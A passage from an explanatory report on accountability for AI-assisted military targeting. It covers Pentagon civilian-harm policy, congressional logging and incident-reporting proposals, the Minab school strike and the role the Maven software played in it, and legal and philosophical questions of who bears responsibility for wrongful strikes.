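The platform was due to enter use on 1 October 2025. The Army had finished three of five trial releases, which included standard incident reports and data storage, but users who tested the platform found it unusable. It never entered service, and continued funding might not have produced a working version on time. A working platform would have put files from different commands into one format that investigators could search. Nothing in the inspector general's findings suggests that it would have recorded the part AI played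 in a strike, but the department could have added a field for that.

Some of the gaps predate the cuts. The Joint Staff's instructions set no minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult. In 2021 the inspector general found Central Command's casualty paperwork so inconsistent that the command could not show that its subordinates were following policy, but the same review concluded that they had followed the rules for choosing and striking targets.

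The inspector general's own staff met some of the obstacles that an outside investigator would face. Policy officials refused to let them observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the plan's progress. One official in the same policy office said the tool's data was incomplete and inaccurate.

The inspector general concluded that the department may not comply with its civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The Pentagon disputes much of this. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department complies because it has appointed the official the law calls for and its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence still has full-time staff. The Joint Staff asked the inspector general to delete several criticisms, but he kept them because the Joint Staff offered no new evidence. A spokesperson told Stars and Stripes (2026) that final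 decisions were pending and that the department remained committed to minimising civilian harm.

Wes Bryant, the centre's chief of civilian harm assessments until 2025, was harsher, describing what remains of it to The Intercept (2026) as "a shell on paper with no budget, no mandate or real mission". By August, Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) had reported that hundreds of civilian deaths since the cuts might lead the department to restore part of the program.

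AI may also come to write part of the record. According to The Intercept (2026), the centre built a prototype assistant that helps staff analyse data about civilians during operations. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97%, which could let staff assess many more targets. But the assistant can make mistakes too, so an investigator would need to know which version was used, what prompts it was given and what sources it used, as well as the same details for the software that nominated the target.

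### What each remedy would supply

Two proposals in Congress address parts of the problem. One is Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. The other is an incident-reporting programme in the House version of the 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. The Pentagon could adopt other remedies on its own.

| Remedy | What it would supply | What would still be missing |
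|---|---|---|
| Logging rule (Senate bill) | Potentially the inputs, version, settings, output and approver's actions | The model's reasons |
| AI label in every strike file | Whether staff used AI, and for what | Nearly everything else |
| Incident reports by suppliers (Senate bill) | Defects and tampering that only the supplier can see | Most individual strikes |
| Incident programme (House bill) | Reports of unintended harm from staff and contractors | Cases that nobody connects with AI |
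| Standard questions for harm assessments | Comparable files on civilian harm | Anything that staff failed to save before the strike |

Logging would supply the most. Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to support lethal targeting until a senior official had confirmed in writing that the system met several requirements. One is to have "logging, auditability, and record-retention mechanisms" good enough for an investigation. The bill does not list what the logs must contain or how long the department must keep them, so much would depend on rules that the Pentagon would write for itself. (The EU's logging duties do not apply to armed forces.)

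The bill would also require an identified decision-maker, or a chain of them, for each such system. These people would need access to the information behind important outputs, but only "to the extent technically feasible". The qualification is sensible because the department can't supply reasons that nobody knows how to extract from a model. But it also gives the department an excuse to withhold information, and an investigator would have to determine whether the information was unobtainable or just inconvenient to provide.

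Storage space is a minor obstacle to keeping records of target nominations. If an army saved two gigabytes of images and text for each of 1,000 nominations a day, it would accumulate about 730 terabytes a year, which fits on a few dozen large hard disks. Security is a stronger objection to keeping these records, because an enemy who stole them would learn how the army finds its targets.

A label stating whether AI was used would take even less effort, and it would have answered Airwars' question about al-Rawi. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, already has a standard disclosure for intelligence products that it makes with AI. But the label has to stay attached as information moves from a report to a database to a map. It also becomes less useful as AI use spreads, and Frank Whitworth said when he ran the agency that he wanted to use AI "for everything,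 not just targeting". If almost every strike file carries the label, investigators will need to know whether AI found the building, ranked it or only shortened a report about it.

The Senate bill's reporting duty for suppliers is mostly about security. It would apply to companies that provide large general-purpose models the defence secretary has designated as significant for national security. They would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model, foreign intrusion or tampering with training data, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or "materially concerning model behavior". Wrongful strikes are not on the list, although the secretary could require notice of other incidents. A model that kept listing abandoned depots as active might count as a significant risk to operations. But the supplier could report the problem only if it noticed it, and it may not see what its model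 does on a classified network.

The House programme comes closer to covering a wrongful strike. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (Brown, Joe and colleagues, 2026) describes the May 2026 draft, which defines an incident to include any event in which an AI system causes, or could foreseeably cause, unintended harm. A strike on a shelter that the software had listed as a depot would seem to qualify. Soldiers, civilian employees and contractors could report in good faith through a protected channel. The draft's only assurance to contractors is that a report will not by itself lead to adverse contract action, and Brown and colleagues expect that some contractors may become more hesitant to share unfinished models with the government.

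Such a programme still depends on somebody knowing that AI was involved. By its own account, Central Command could not have said whether al-Rawi's death belonged in the programme. Without labels or logs, the reports would mostly cover failures obvious to the people using the software, and would leave out a wrong nomination that everyone took for ordinary bad intelligence.

The House passed its FY 2027 defense policy bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, with Democrats citing the military action involving Iran and the level of spending. The Senate committee's version calls for a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, but MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* lists no logging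 rule for targeting among the bill's provisions. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's text.

The Pentagon can, without Congress, write the list of standard questions that the inspector general found missing, and it could include a question on whether AI helped to find, rank or describe the target. Staff would then have to look for the answer within weeks of a strike, while the logs probably still existed, rather than two years later when a journalist asked.

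## The Minab school strike of 28 February 2026

On the first day of the American war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry say that the missiles were American and that a military database still listed the school as part of a base.

The inquiry began in March 2026, and at last report the Pentagon had not published the findings. Most of what the public knows about them comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, whose September article the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A July CNN report relies on three unnamed sources. The satellite images are firmer evidence because several organisations examined them and arrived at similar dates.

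### A base that became a school

In 2013 the school and a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) were part of one compound. Between February and September 2016, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), a wall went up between the school and the rest of the compound. The school also got its own entrance, without a security post. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In an image from December 2025, dozens of people were apparently playing in the yard, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek summary of the CNN report.

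*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts the school less than 100 yards from the IRGC's naval installation. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand said the school served the children of IRGC naval personnel and accused Iran of using civilians as shields. Even if she is right about the families, the pupils were civilians, and the attacker had to check what the building was.

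At least one American analyst noticed that the site had changed. Bloomberg reported in June that the analyst recorded the change as early as 2019, in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. The September article does not make clear whether the note identified the site as a school, as some headlines said, or only described new construction. Either would have given staff a reason to look at a recent image.

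The outdated information came from the Modernized Integrated Database and from MARS, a newer platform with AI features that will eventually replace it, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both. When Bloomberg asked about the databases' flaws, a spokesperson did not address them directly and referred in general terms to the thorough work of the agency's analysts, The Decoder reported.

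### The rush to build a target list

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded the overwhelming air assault that hit more than 1,000 targets on the war's first day. According to The New Indian Express, negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, and staff had only days to assess and approve the targets.

Analysts could not update every record in time. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, and that analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first (summarised in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). This order made some sense because a launcher can move overnight, but a building's use can also change, as it had at Minab years earlier.

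The IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the school site, still classified as an IRGC facility, into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and it became one of the targets recommended for the first day. The officials Bloomberg cited did not explain whether the site was recommended because of Maven's ranking or a person's judgement. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Their account describes the campaign in general and does not establish what Maven did with this site.

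The published reporting does not show that AI chose the school as a target. The classification predated Maven's use in this war, and any planner searching the database for IRGC naval sites could have found the same entry. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role, although early reports had suggested that one such as Claude selected the target.

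### The checks that failed

CNN's sources said the target-development system warned users that some of the data was years old and needed rechecking. Sites with such a warning needed a senior officer's approval to go on the strike list. Senior commanders approved some of these sites, including the school, and two of the three sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The sources also said this contributed directly to the strike. Central Command declined to comment because the inquiry was still open.

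Officials cited by Bloomberg instead stressed that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain where this expectation came from.

Palantir denied that it was responsible for the data in the system or for spotting faults in the intelligence. It also said that nothing so far pointed to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, and that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contracts specify. Palantir has an obvious interest in saying this, but no published account contradicts its description of the contract. Its reply does not settle whether anyone told the staff what Maven would not check. Palantir employs former senior officers inside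 Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, and they could have told the staff.

The two news reports are difficult to reconcile. CNN reported that one system had already warned that the data was old and people overrode it, while Bloomberg reported that staff relied on Maven to flag old data, which it had not been designed to do. The reports could both be right if the warnings did not appear on Maven's display, or if commanders saw them and more junior staff did not. The unpublished inquiry may well settle this.

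The warning was also weak. From it, the officer would have learned only that the entry was old. Much of the list was old too, so the warning would not have distinguished the school from hundreds of real military sites with equally old files.

According to The New Indian Express, officials said confidence in the site's military classification remained high through the later human reviews. If those reviewers relied on the same database as the software, their approvals did little to verify the classification.

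Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News reports that the command later refilled a handful of posts. Staffing was only part of the reason. Officials had also decided to leave the team out of planning. The team's reviews had been routine in recent years, though not mandatory, and one would have included mapping the civilian surroundings. It's unclear whether that would have raised doubts about the school.

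### The missiles and the dead

American and Israeli strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45 a.m., according to Amnesty International (2026). Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds. In July, the Associated Press (2026) referred more cautiously to at least one American missile. Da Mata and Samimi report in *Schools Under Fire* that the attack also hit 12 structures in the adjoining IRGC compound.

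The timing of the second missile is uncertain. A photo caption published by Fox News mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. Outlook India writes that children had gathered around their teachers after the first missile when the second hit them, but it cites no witness or other source.

Casualty figures differ, partly because many date from the first weeks. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Michigan Public, 2026) gave an early minimum. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the most detailed official count, which comes from the prosecutor in Minab.

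| Source | Reported deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in Aydogan | 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Michigan Public, March | At least 165 civilians |
| UN and Iranian officials, in Livingstone, March | At least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12 |
| Prosecutor in Minab, April, in DeCamp | 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers |
| Klare, May | Over 170, mostly pupils |
| Bloomberg, September, in the Los Angeles Times | More than 150, including at least 123 children |

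The other ten victims in the prosecutor's count were seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a pregnant teacher's unborn child. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran cited his total in September, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*. His count of 120 pupils and Bloomberg's count of 123 children could both be correct if a few of the dead children did not attend the school. The figure of 168 children is harder to reconcile with these counts. It may have started as a count of everyone who died, which is how Livingstone uses the number.

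In March, Zand doubted the Iranian figures because they all came from the government and residents spoke of 65 dead boys at what the press called a girls' school. The prosecutor, who also works for the Iranian state, later counted 73 boys and 47 girls. Airwars explains in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that it has since published the names and ages of those killed, so outsiders no longer have to rely only on official totals.

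### What part AI played

According to published accounts, AI did not introduce the error. It also failed to catch the error, and may have sped up the process that carried it forward.

| Failure | AI's part | Likely result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| The database listed the school as an IRGC facility | No known part | The same wrong entry |
| The analyst's note was in another system | Failed to catch it | The same, unless someone searched that system |
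| Staff had days to prepare more than 1,000 targets | Sped up the work | A shorter list, more staff or even hastier checks |
| Commanders approved targets despite warnings | No known part | Probably the same choice |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old data | Failed to catch it, and may have discouraged other checks | No false reassurance, but no guarantee of a check |
| Later reviewers accepted the classification | Failed to catch it | Probably the same |
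| The civilian-harm team did not review the site | No known part | The same |

The effect of speed is the hardest to judge. Bloomberg's sources said that preparing lists of proposed targets used to take hours, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. If they meant hours for a whole list, doing it by hand would have made little difference to a schedule of several days. If they meant, say, three hours per target, 1,000 targets would have taken 3,000 hours, or more than twelve days for a team of 20 working 12-hour shifts. An assault of this size could not then have been ready on time without many more people.

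A smaller assault might still have included the school. If planners had picked 300 of the 1,000 targets at random, the school would have had a 30% chance of being on the list. The real chance was probably higher because the IRGC's navy was a priority.

Reliance on Maven is a better reason to assign AI some of the blame. A planner who believes that software is looking for outdated entries has less reason to open a recent image. If even one planner would have checked the site but left it to Maven, the children might have survived had that planner not relied on the software. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. They could have asked about this, but the public doesn't know of any answers. Amnesty International has called for the investigation to examine how AI may have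 influenced each step from intelligence gathering to the final decision, and to publish the results.

### The American response and the UN's finding

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. The Trump administration initially tried to blame Iran. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, Zee News reported in *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

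On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. Central Command had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to people briefed on the inquiry. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) described the finding as the Pentagon accepting responsibility, but the government had not publicly accepted responsibility as of September. President Trump said on 14 July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Admiral Cooper has gone further, testifying that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

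Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch (2026) said in March that the preliminary findings showed a violation of the laws of war and could not be "boiled down to a blameless mistake". On 17 September, the UN's fact-finding mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to the Hindustan Times, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a strike the same day on Lamerd, where 22 people died.

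This finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission also accused the United States of attacking indiscriminately, which is a different charge from deliberately killing children, and what would have to be proved in court about intent is a separate question. But the public evidence supports the mission's main factual point. The playground had been visible in satellite images for years, and checking a recent image of a fixed site days before a planned attack seems feasible even with 1,000 targets to prepare.

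The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report, and two statements from the administration did not explain why the school was on the list. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians". White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes.

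Hegseth announced the full investigation in March and said of the truth, "we'll share it when we have it". In October, Bloomberg reported that his advisers planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. That deadline would have little effect if the Pentagon could keep describing the investigation as unfinished.

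### Using AI to recheck targets

Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office have made dozens of changes to the Maven software since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of another Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The command has also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

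A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures. Their development after the strike shows that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had a duty to provide one earlier.

Public information may help most, because it could contradict a wrong entry in the military's own files. Some experts have proposed automatic comparisons with services such as Google Maps. The Minab school operated openly, so such a check might have caught the error if the service listed the school. But Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases, so if staff remove a site from one strike list and nobody fixes the underlying entry, another planner can nominate it again.

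People must also have time to act on the flags. If the software flagged 100 of 1,000 targets and each took a civilian-harm specialist half an hour to review, one specialist would need 50 hours and a team of ten would need five. Commanders could also set the new flags aside, as CNN's sources say they did with the old warnings. Some defence officials and outside experts privately think a repeat of Minab is still quite likely, according to 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of the Bloomberg report.

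Central Command could test the new functions by running them on February's target list, using only information available before the strike. The test would have to show whether the functions flag the school and how many genuine military sites they also flag.

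## Who can be held responsible for a wrongful strike

Even if the Pentagon published everything it knows about Minab, lawyers would still disagree about whether a court could convict anyone or order anyone to pay compensation. The warehouse example is easier to analyze because it is invented, so nobody can dispute its facts. This time, the example assumes that the decision record is complete.

Suppose a military database lists a building as a fuel depot, based on a three-year-old report. The enemy has since moved out and families have moved in. Software built by a private company recommends the building as a target. An officer approves it after four minutes without opening a recent image, which would have shown children's bicycles in the yard. His commander has told the staff to clear 1,000 targets in three days. The strike kills eleven people. Everyone involved believed the building held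 fuel, and none of them wanted to kill civilians.

### The officer who approved the strike

The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects, or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. The treaty's third part, *General Principles of Criminal Law*, defines intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and knows of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists.

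The officer meant to attack a fuel depot, not to kill civilians, and did not know that any were there. Under the treaty, a mistake of fact clears a defendant if it "negates the mental element", and his mistake does. The text does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so an officer who honestly believed what he read is protected from conviction even if he spent only four minutes on the file. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) describes the general problem that when a person relies on an algorithm, there may be no human with the required state of mind.

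More people could be held responsible for a wrongful strike if the law required only recklessness or negligence rather than intent. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and negligence means missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) finds that several international courts have accepted recklessness as sufficient for criminal intent, though not consistently. By contrast, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites a 2008 ICC decision for the view that crimes of this kind require direct intent. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (Cox, 2021) treats the question as unsettled.

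The choice of standard matters a great deal in the warehouse case, as does what the officer had noticed.

| What the officer knew | Intent or knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entry looked sound, and he had made every reasonable check | No | No | No |
| He never looked at the date of the entry | No | Probably not | Probably |
| He saw that the entry was three years old and went ahead | No | Possibly | Yes |
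| He knew that families lived there | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As the second and third rows show, an officer who reads the date and goes ahead runs a greater legal risk than one who never looks. A prosecutor could argue that the latter officer avoided looking on purpose, but would have to prove it. Software that hides the date has the same effect as not looking, because it keeps officers unaware of the risk. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of an earlier article by Bo, argues that even if courts lowered the standard, most cases of people working with such machines would still fall short of it, because the technology changes what people perceive.

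Wrongful strikes usually bring no criminal charges, even when no AI is involved. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military called the attack a "tragic accident" and disciplined 16 people, but brought no criminal charges. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) considered the killings reckless or negligent but not purposeful. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the lack of charges "inexplicable" and pointed out that recklessness or negligence can still be criminal under American military law.

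Sifton's point applies to the warehouse case too. The United States has not joined the ICC, so if the officer were American, any trial would most likely be a court-martial. American military law includes negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, neither of which requires intent to kill. The careless officer could therefore still be prosecuted, but only if someone in his own armed forces decided to do so.

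An officer on the loop, whose only job was to stop the system, might be harder to convict at the ICC because failing to stop it would be an omission. According to Bo's *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022), liability for committing a crime by omission seems to cover only crimes defined by causing a result. The Rome Statute defines its crimes of unlawful attack by conduct, such as directing or launching the attack. The parallel crimes in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians, do require death or serious injury, so a national court applying them might have more room to convict. Bo expects omissions to become the usual issue as people move from choosing targets to supervising machines.

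Kevin Jon Heller, the international lawyer whom Bo is answering, doubts that AI changes much. He points out that a soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank commits no crime either. In his view, the accountability gap autonomous weapons create matters only if it is larger than the one human soldiers already leave. Bo agrees that the gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. She also objects that we lack good statistics on human targeting errors to compare with machine errors, and that the two are hard to separate anyway.

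Heller's argument works for the single case of the warehouse, since an analyst with a paper file could have made the same mistake and escaped conviction in the same way. It works less well for a whole campaign, because an army that makes a mistake in a smaller share of its strikes but hits far more targets can still carry out more wrongful strikes for which nobody is held responsible. Courts have not yet addressed this problem. When Bo wrote in May 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system.

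### The commander who set the pace

The commander seems the more promising defendant, because he created the conditions for the mistake and because the law on commanders is stricter. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible if four things are true:

1. Forces under his effective command and control committed crimes.
2. He knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing or about to commit them.
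3. He did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, repress them or report them for investigation.
4. The crimes resulted from his failure to control his forces properly.

The "should have known" standard is close to negligence and far easier to prove than the officer's intent. But if the officer made an honest mistake, he committed no crime under the statute, so the case against the commander fails on the first condition, that a subordinate committed a crime. The court would then not consider whether 1,000 targets in three days was reasonable.

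Software cannot take the place of a subordinate in command responsibility. Spadaro explains in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that this form of responsibility presupposes a relationship between people, and that a commander's control over people differs in kind from control over a weapon.

The commander can be guilty even if the officer is innocent, unless the commander was mistaken too. The treaty also covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". If the commander knew about the families and let the officer, who did not know, approve the strike, a court could convict the commander as the perpetrator.

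An intermediate case is harder. Suppose a commander learns after the first day that 5% of an AI system's target nominations are wrong, and he keeps up the pace of strikes. If errors are independent, the chance that the next 100 strikes include no mistake is about 0.6%, so at least one will almost certainly hit the wrong target. Yet he can say of each target that it was 95% likely to be lawful. A court that examined each attack separately might find no intent in any of them. If the court accepted recklessness as grounds for liability, it could examine his decision to continue, which seems the better focus.

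Prosecutors would have a harder task if an intelligence agency had run the strike. They would have to prove that a civilian superior, such as the agency's director, knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, not just that the superior "should have known".

Assaad and Dorsey write that command responsibility persists whatever technology an army uses, and they are right about the commander's duties. He had to make sure that his staff verified targets. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot excuse poor checks by pointing to its own haste, and this applies to him too. His superiors could dismiss him for failing in this duty, but such a failure does not necessarily meet the conditions for a war crime. The officer had no duty to disobey, because an order to bomb a fuel depot is not manifestly unlawful.

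### The state

A state can be responsible for a wrongful strike even if no individual is guilty. International law treats what soldiers do as soldiers as the conduct of their state. If this conduct breaks one of the state's obligations, the state must stop and make reparation. The UN's International Law Commission set out these rules in 2001, and they require no particular state of mind unless the broken obligation itself does. The Rome Statute expressly leaves state responsibility unaffected. Several small failures by different people, none of them criminal, can therefore amount to a single breach by the state.

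In the warehouse case, the likely breach is of the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. Checking a recent image was feasible because the building could not move. The UN's fact-finding mission reached a similar conclusion about Minab.

Lawyers sometimes call this responsibility without fault, which is only partly accurate. Nobody has to prove a guilty mind, but the duty to verify targets requires only what was reasonable. If the staff had made every feasible check and still missed the families, there would have been no breach and no legal duty to pay. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) notes that no one is criminally liable when an autonomous weapon does something terrible without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She proposes making states pay for serious violations, as companies pay for accidents.

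The survivors would have difficulty finding a court to hear their claim. Foreign courts generally cannot hear claims against a state for what its armed forces did in war, a rule that the International Court of Justice upheld for Germany in 2012. That court hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In the United States, people can sue the federal government for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the act excludes claims that arise from the military's combatant activities in wartime and claims that arise in a foreign country. Suing the officer personally would not help, because American law generally substitutes the government as the defendant.

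That leaves diplomacy and voluntary payment. As the al-Rawi family found, a government can send its condolences without sending money or an explanation.

Hathaway and Khan drew on the US military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and found that mistakes were far more common than officials generally acknowledged, and that many came from repeated faults in the system. Hathaway, who wrote the proposals for reform without Khan, argues that convicting more individuals would not reduce such errors and that stressing the state's legal obligation to correct the system would be more effective. The warehouse example supports her argument, because jailing the officer would leave every other outdated entry in the database. But if no court enforces the obligation, compliance depends on the goodwill of the government that broke it, so her approach needs an outside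 body to check whether the system has been repaired.

### The company that built the tool

The International Criminal Court can try only individuals, so it could not try a company. It could try an engineer for assisting a crime, but only if the engineer acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who meant to help an army find fuel depots would not meet that test.

A civil suit in the United States is more realistic, though the company may have a defence. The Supreme Court created it in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), after a Marine helicopter pilot drowned in a crash. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The court held that a contractor is protected if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the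 government of the equipment's dangers. Otherwise, people could challenge the government's design choices by suing its suppliers.

Several lower courts then went further and barred almost any suit against a contractor that worked under military command in combat. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that in April 2026 with *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016, a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, had blown himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Army's investigation mainly blamed Fluor, which had let him walk around the base unescorted and borrow tools he used to build the bomb. The blast permanently disabled Winston Hencely, a soldier, who sued Fluor for negligence.

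The court let him proceed by six votes to three. Federal law displaces such a claim only where the contractor's action can fairly count as the military's own decision, and Fluor had allegedly broken the military's instructions. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the constitution gives the war power exclusively to the federal government. He warned that Fluor would blame the military in its defense, and could demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders about wartime policy.

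Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* reports that plaintiffs may now proceed by showing a gap between what the government wanted and what the company did. In the warehouse case, much would depend on why the officer's screen did not show the age of the entry. If the Pentagon had specified a display without dates, and the company had warned it of the danger, the company would probably have a defence. That defence would probably fail if the specification said nothing about dates and the company left them out. The court also repeated that the defence is generally unavailable for stock products, which could matter to suppliers of general-purpose language models. The families would have their strongest case if the contract required the date and a software fault removed it.

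Even if the plaintiffs defeated this defence, they would still have to show that the company owed a duty to people in a foreign war zone, and that the missing date caused the deaths although an officer had approved the strike. They could not challenge the decision to attack, because the military made it. They would need the specification, which is probably classified, and the government can ask a judge to keep military secrets out of the case. A company can also reply, as Palantir did after Minab, that its customer was responsible for the data.

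The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could restore the wider protection, as it has done for contractors in atomic weapons testing, or narrow what remains.

### Whether anyone is to blame

A court's failure to convict anyone does not show that nobody deserves blame. Some philosophers have argued that with certain machines nobody does. Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

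1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour well enough.
2. Some machines learn while in use, so their makers cannot foresee what they will do and their operators cannot fully control it.
3. Neither the makers nor the operators are then responsible for what such a machine does.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007):

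1. It is wrong to wage war by a method for which nobody can justly take responsibility when it kills.
2. The programmers are not responsible for an autonomous weapon's choices if they disclosed that it might choose unexpectedly.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because his orders do not determine what the weapon chooses.
4. The weapon cannot bear responsibility because there is no way to punish it.
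5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Neither argument fits the warehouse case well. The software did not choose to attack, and its mistake was foreseeable because database entries are known to go out of date. The officer and the commander could both have done something about it. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues more broadly that AI continues a long trend, from artillery to strategic bombing, of putting distance between those who use force and those who suffer it, and that the moral structure of responsibility stays the same.

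A fair test of Matthias's and Sparrow's arguments requires changing the facts of the case so that the entry is a week old, the software has passed demanding trials, and the officer has spent an hour on the images. But the model has mistaken a rooftop heating system for fuel pipes, a kind of error that no trial had revealed, and the officer sees pipes too.

One reply is that the commander accepted the risk, because he knew the system would make some errors even though he could not have foreseen this one. Armies already hold officers responsible for artillery that lands off target. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought that blaming the commander becomes more unfair as weapons become more autonomous. The disagreement is about what the commander is to blame for. If he took an unreasonable gamble with other people's lives, he is to blame for that, however little he knew about heating systems,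 but if the gamble was reasonable, perhaps nobody did wrong. Perhaps nobody does wrong either when a well-made bomb breaks a fin in flight and hits a house, and few people conclude from this that armies may not use bombs. For that reason, Sparrow's first premise seems too strong. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion, arguing that ordinary moral thinking about war is enough to assign blame for wrongful killing by autonomous weapons.

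Another reply, proposed by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), is that a person of high enough rank could agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does. Agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy, so a general who agrees to this is no guiltier of the heating-pipe error than anyone else. But the families would have a person who must explain the strike and perhaps resign over it, so the arrangement could close an accountability gap even if a responsibility gap remained. It also gives the general a strong reason to test the software, though it is fair only if the general has the power to refuse to use it.

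### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

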